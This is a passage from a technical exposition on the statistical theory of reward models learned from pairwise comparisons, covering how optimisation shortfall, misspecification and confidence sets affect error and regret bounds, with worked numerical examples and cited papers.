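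With 100,000 comparisons, $\log(N/\delta) = 100$ and a shortfall of 0.01 nats per comparison, the statistical term is 200 and the solver's term is 1,000. (Some proofs, including the one in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (2025), use a Hellinger distance half as large, which makes the terms 100 and 500.) The shortfall raises the typical error allowed in the win probability from 4.5 to 11 percentage points. With a million comparisons, the allowed error would fall to 1.4 points for an exact fit, but only to 10 for a fit with the same shortfall per comparison.

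Most of this increase reflects error that can actually occur. If every true probability is 50% and a network always forecasts 57%, its expected shortfall is about 0.01 nats per comparison. A lasting shortfall of that size therefore allows an error of at least 7 points, so the bound of 10 is at most 3 points too high.

The total shortfall must stay below 200 nats to keep the solver's term no larger than the statistical one. That is an average of 0.002 nats per comparison for 100,000 comparisons and 0.0002 for a million, so more data require a more precise solver, as with follow-the-perturbed-leader.

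This result requires $\hat P$ to belong to the class of $N$ functions. The logarithmic term of 100 therefore cannot apply to networks that can fit every label, since they form a far larger class. Averaging the forecasts of several networks can also produce a function outside the class. The averages of five members form a class of at most $N^5$ functions, which raises the logarithmic term from 100 to at most 500.

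Second, nobody can observe $S$, because the true function is unknown. A developer could estimate the true function's loss from the noise floor, but with ten votes per pair, that estimate has a bias of about 5,000 nats, as calculated earlier, which is far above the limit of 200.

For linear rewards with a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|\eta\|^2$ on the weights, stopping training at a point with gradient $g$ leaves the objective within $\|g\|^2/(2\lambda)$ of its minimum. With $\lambda = 1$ and a gradient of length 1, the gap is at most half a nat over the whole dataset. This bound depends on convexity, so it does not extend to training all the layers of a neural network.

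Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the expected loss of a deep reward network without counting functions. Their bound has one term for the randomness of the data and another for the network's limited capacity. They assume an exact maximiser and do not study optimisation. If training instead ends $a$ nats per comparison above the lowest training loss that the architecture allows, their bound increases by $a$. When reward differences lie between −1 and 1, the curvature of the logistic loss limits the resulting mean squared error in those differences to $10.2\,a$. For $a = 0.01$, that is a root-mean-square error of at most 0.32.

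### From reward errors to the responses a model gives

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the policy computed from a learned reward falls short of the best penalised policy by at most $\eta$ times the mean squared reward error, averaged over responses from a policy between the two. If every reward is off by at most 0.1 and $\eta = 1$, the loss is at most 0.01. Without the penalty, choosing the response with the highest learned reward could lose up to 0.2. For the same reward errors, the penalised bound exceeds 0.2 when $\eta$ is above 20.

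A solver shortfall of $s$ nats per comparison also adds a term to the regret bound for greedy sampling. This term is of order $e^\eta d\, s$ per round, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. With $\eta = 1$ and $d = 10$, $e^\eta d\, s$ is 0.27 for $s = 0.01$ and 0.0027 for $s = 0.0001$. Reducing the shortfall a hundredfold therefore reduces the added term a hundredfold, unlike in MinMaxDB.

Developers also use reward networks to pick the best of $N$ sampled responses. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) shows that the expected loss, compared with picking the truly best response in the sample, is at most $N$ times the network's mean absolute error. With 16 responses and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.16. If the root-mean-square error is also 0.01, the limit falls to $\sqrt{2N}$ times that error, or about 0.057, because only the errors on the best and the chosen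 response matter.

### Confidence sets and inexact searches

In an algorithm that uses a confidence set, the solver can fail in the initial fit or in the search over the set, and the two failures have different consequences.

Suppose there are four candidate reward functions, of which $R_3$ is the true one. The set includes any function within 3 nats of the fit, which is about $\log(N/\delta)$ for $N = 4$ and $\delta = 0.2$.

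| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Reward of response A | Reward of response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | −100 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $R_2$ | −101 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $R_3$ (true) | −102.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $R_4$ | −105 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An exact solver finds $R_1$, so the set contains $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$. The lowest possible rewards are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so a pessimistic learner correctly chooses B.

If the solver returns $R_3$ as its best fit, the threshold drops to −105.5 and the set also includes $R_4$. The lower bounds fall to 0.1 and 0.4, which are looser but still valid, and the learner still chooses B. A worse fit can only enlarge the set, so it never removes the true function.

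Now suppose the fit is exact but the search for A's worst reward stops at $R_2$. It returns 0.8, which is not a lower bound because A's true reward is 0.3. The learner chooses A and loses 0.3.

The likelihood argument in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows for an imperfect fit because its limit on how far a candidate's log-likelihood can exceed the true function's applies to whichever candidate the solver returns. But enlarging the set to allow for an imperfect fit also admits functions with larger errors. With $\log(N/\delta) = 100$, functions in the set can have a total squared error of up to 300 when the fit is exact, and up to 1,300 when its log-likelihood is 1,000 nats below the true function's. Over 100,000 comparisons, the permitted typical error rises from 5.5 to 11 percentage points.

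This protection disappears if the set is a ball of fixed radius around the fit. In the earlier example, a developer who assumed an exact fit would allow a total squared error of 200. If the actual error is 500, the true function lies outside the ball. Algorithms that add an uncertainty bonus to a fitted reward have the same problem and need a larger bonus to allow for the shortfall.

Suppose an inexact search returns, for every policy, a value at most $\tau$ above the true minimum. The policy with the highest returned value then has a true minimum within $\tau$ of the best, so the guarantee weakens by at most $\tau$. But when a search over neural networks stops at a local minimum, we don't know how much lower the global minimum is, so we can't bound $\tau$. The proof in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the reward function exactly minimises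 an objective combining the policy's advantage with the prediction loss.

### Theorems that carry an explicit error term

Some recent theorems leave the solver's error as an unspecified term. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) suggests using a neural network trained by online gradient descent as the regression oracle, then treats the oracle as a black box with a given error bound.

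*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by deriving the optimisation error from the number of training steps. For $n$ prompts and $T$ steps, it bounds the trained policy's shortfall by order $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$ for gradient ascent on the full dataset and $T^{-1/8} + n^{-1/2}$ for stochastic gradient ascent, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 prompts, the $n^{-1/2}$ term is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the $T$ term falls to 0.01 after 100 million full-dataset steps or $10^{16}$ stochastic steps.

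These results apply to training a policy when the true rewards are available and linear in known features. They also require the training prompts to cover the feature space increasingly well. Under these conditions, all stationary points give the same value of the training objective, so gradient ascent cannot stop at a bad one. This guarantee does not extend to training a neural reward network.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) does concern learning rewards from preferences, but its explicit error comes from an estimate of the environment's hidden state. If that estimate has error $\epsilon_b$ and the reward fit uses a penalty of strength $\zeta$, the bound contains the terms

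$$C_1\frac{\epsilon_b}{\sqrt\zeta} + C_2\sqrt\zeta .$$

A weak penalty magnifies the estimation error, while a strong one biases the reward. The best choice of $\zeta$ is proportional to $\epsilon_b$, which leaves an error of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$. Making the estimate 100 times as accurate therefore reduces this error only tenfold.

No published theorem appears to give an explicit optimisation error for a reward network of ordinary width trained on comparisons by stochastic gradient descent.

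### When optimisation error acts like misspecification

A function class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true function. Foster and Rakhlin show that if some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every context and action, misspecification increases SquareCB's regret by at most $5\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$ over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions. With 10 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the increase is at most 0.16 per round. A solver with a root-mean-square error of $e$ adds a term of the same form, of order $e\sqrt K\,T$, to MinMaxDB's bound.

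In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a regret term that is linear in $T$. According to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), worst-case regret in linear contextual bandits with $d$ features grows at least as fast as $d\sqrt T + \varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a matching upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, to contexts that depend on previous ones.

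Optimisation error is sometimes misspecification in the strict sense. Suppose a developer trains the lower layers of a reward network badly, freezes them, and fits the output layer exactly. The network is now a linear model whose features may be unable to express the true reward. If the best output layer is within 0.001 of the truth everywhere and the model has 4,096 features, the linear term is $0.001 \times \sqrt{4096}$, or 0.064 per round.

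The comparison is less reliable when all layers keep changing. Theorems on misspecification usually require a bound on the error for every input. A low training loss bounds only the average error, so errors on rare responses can still be large, as in the example of invented citations. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* has a weaker requirement, a bound on the error averaged over the contexts and actions in the run. An optimisation error could meet this more easily, but a developer would still have to bound the error on the actions the learner chooses.

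When the class is misspecified, a better fit can even be further from the truth. Li, Han and Jun prove that exact minimisation of the log loss can return a function with a mean absolute error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when another function in the class has an error of only $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose that all true win probabilities are 50% and the class contains two networks:

- One forecasts 50% for 96% of the comparisons and 25% for the rest, so its mean absolute error is 0.01.
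- The other always forecasts 55%, so its mean absolute error is 0.05.

The expected excess log loss is 0.0058 nats for the first network and 0.0050 for the second. An exact solver with enough data therefore picks the second, although its mean absolute error is five times as large. A solver that stopped at the first network would have a shortfall in log loss but a smaller mean absolute error.

Li, Han and Jun analyse a different method, sign-betting regression, whose mean absolute error is at most three times that of the best function in the class, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They prove that no proper learner can guarantee a factor below three. However, for each function, the method has to find the alternative in the class that scores highest against it, then choose the function for which that score is lowest. For neural networks, this replaces one nonconvex minimisation with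 a nested search.

### A weak bound does not mean a bad decision

Suppose response A beats response B 55% of the time. A network that predicts 65% and one that predicts 45% have the same squared error, but a learner that follows the first always chooses A, the better response, while one that follows the second always chooses B. Bounds based on squared error have to allow for the second case.

Solver errors matter less when the best response is clearly better than the others. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the best action always beats every other action by at least $\Delta$. If the misspecification is below about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, the paper's algorithm, which learns only from contexts where its uncertainty is large, has the same regret bound as with a correct model, up to logarithmic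 factors. With 100 features and a gap of 0.2, the threshold is about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a misspecification of that size, the general term $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ would add 0.2 per round to the regret bound, as much as choosing an action 0.2 worse than the best in every round.

Luo and colleagues allow close contests on some prompts. Their margin parameter $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1, and a larger value means that the best response's win probability is rarely close to 50%. They bound decision regret by a constant times the mean squared reward error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.0005, ignoring the constant. A direct argument gives a bound of order 0.01 with no margin condition, because a wrong choice can add no more regret than the errors on the two responses. The margin result therefore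 improves the rate only when $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2.

Their experiments measure the regret of the chosen actions. In the first, they varied network width from 4 to 4,096 neurons and depth from 3 to 13 layers. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose for the largest ones, and a broad range of sizes came close to the lowest regret. In the second, they made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by redrawing their win probabilities between 40% and 60%, and regret increased. Neither experiment isolates solver quality, because the first varies the architecture and the second varies the labels.

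No published experiment appears to vary only how well the solver fits a neural reward network and measure the resulting decision regret. A researcher could do this by running MinMaxDB on simulated labels from a known reward function, with 1, 10 and 100 gradient steps per comparison. Because the true rewards are known, the researcher could compute both the squared error and the likelihood shortfall exactly. If regret fell in proportion to the squared error instead of its square root, the worst-case bound would greatly overstate the regret caused by an imperfect solver on that problem.
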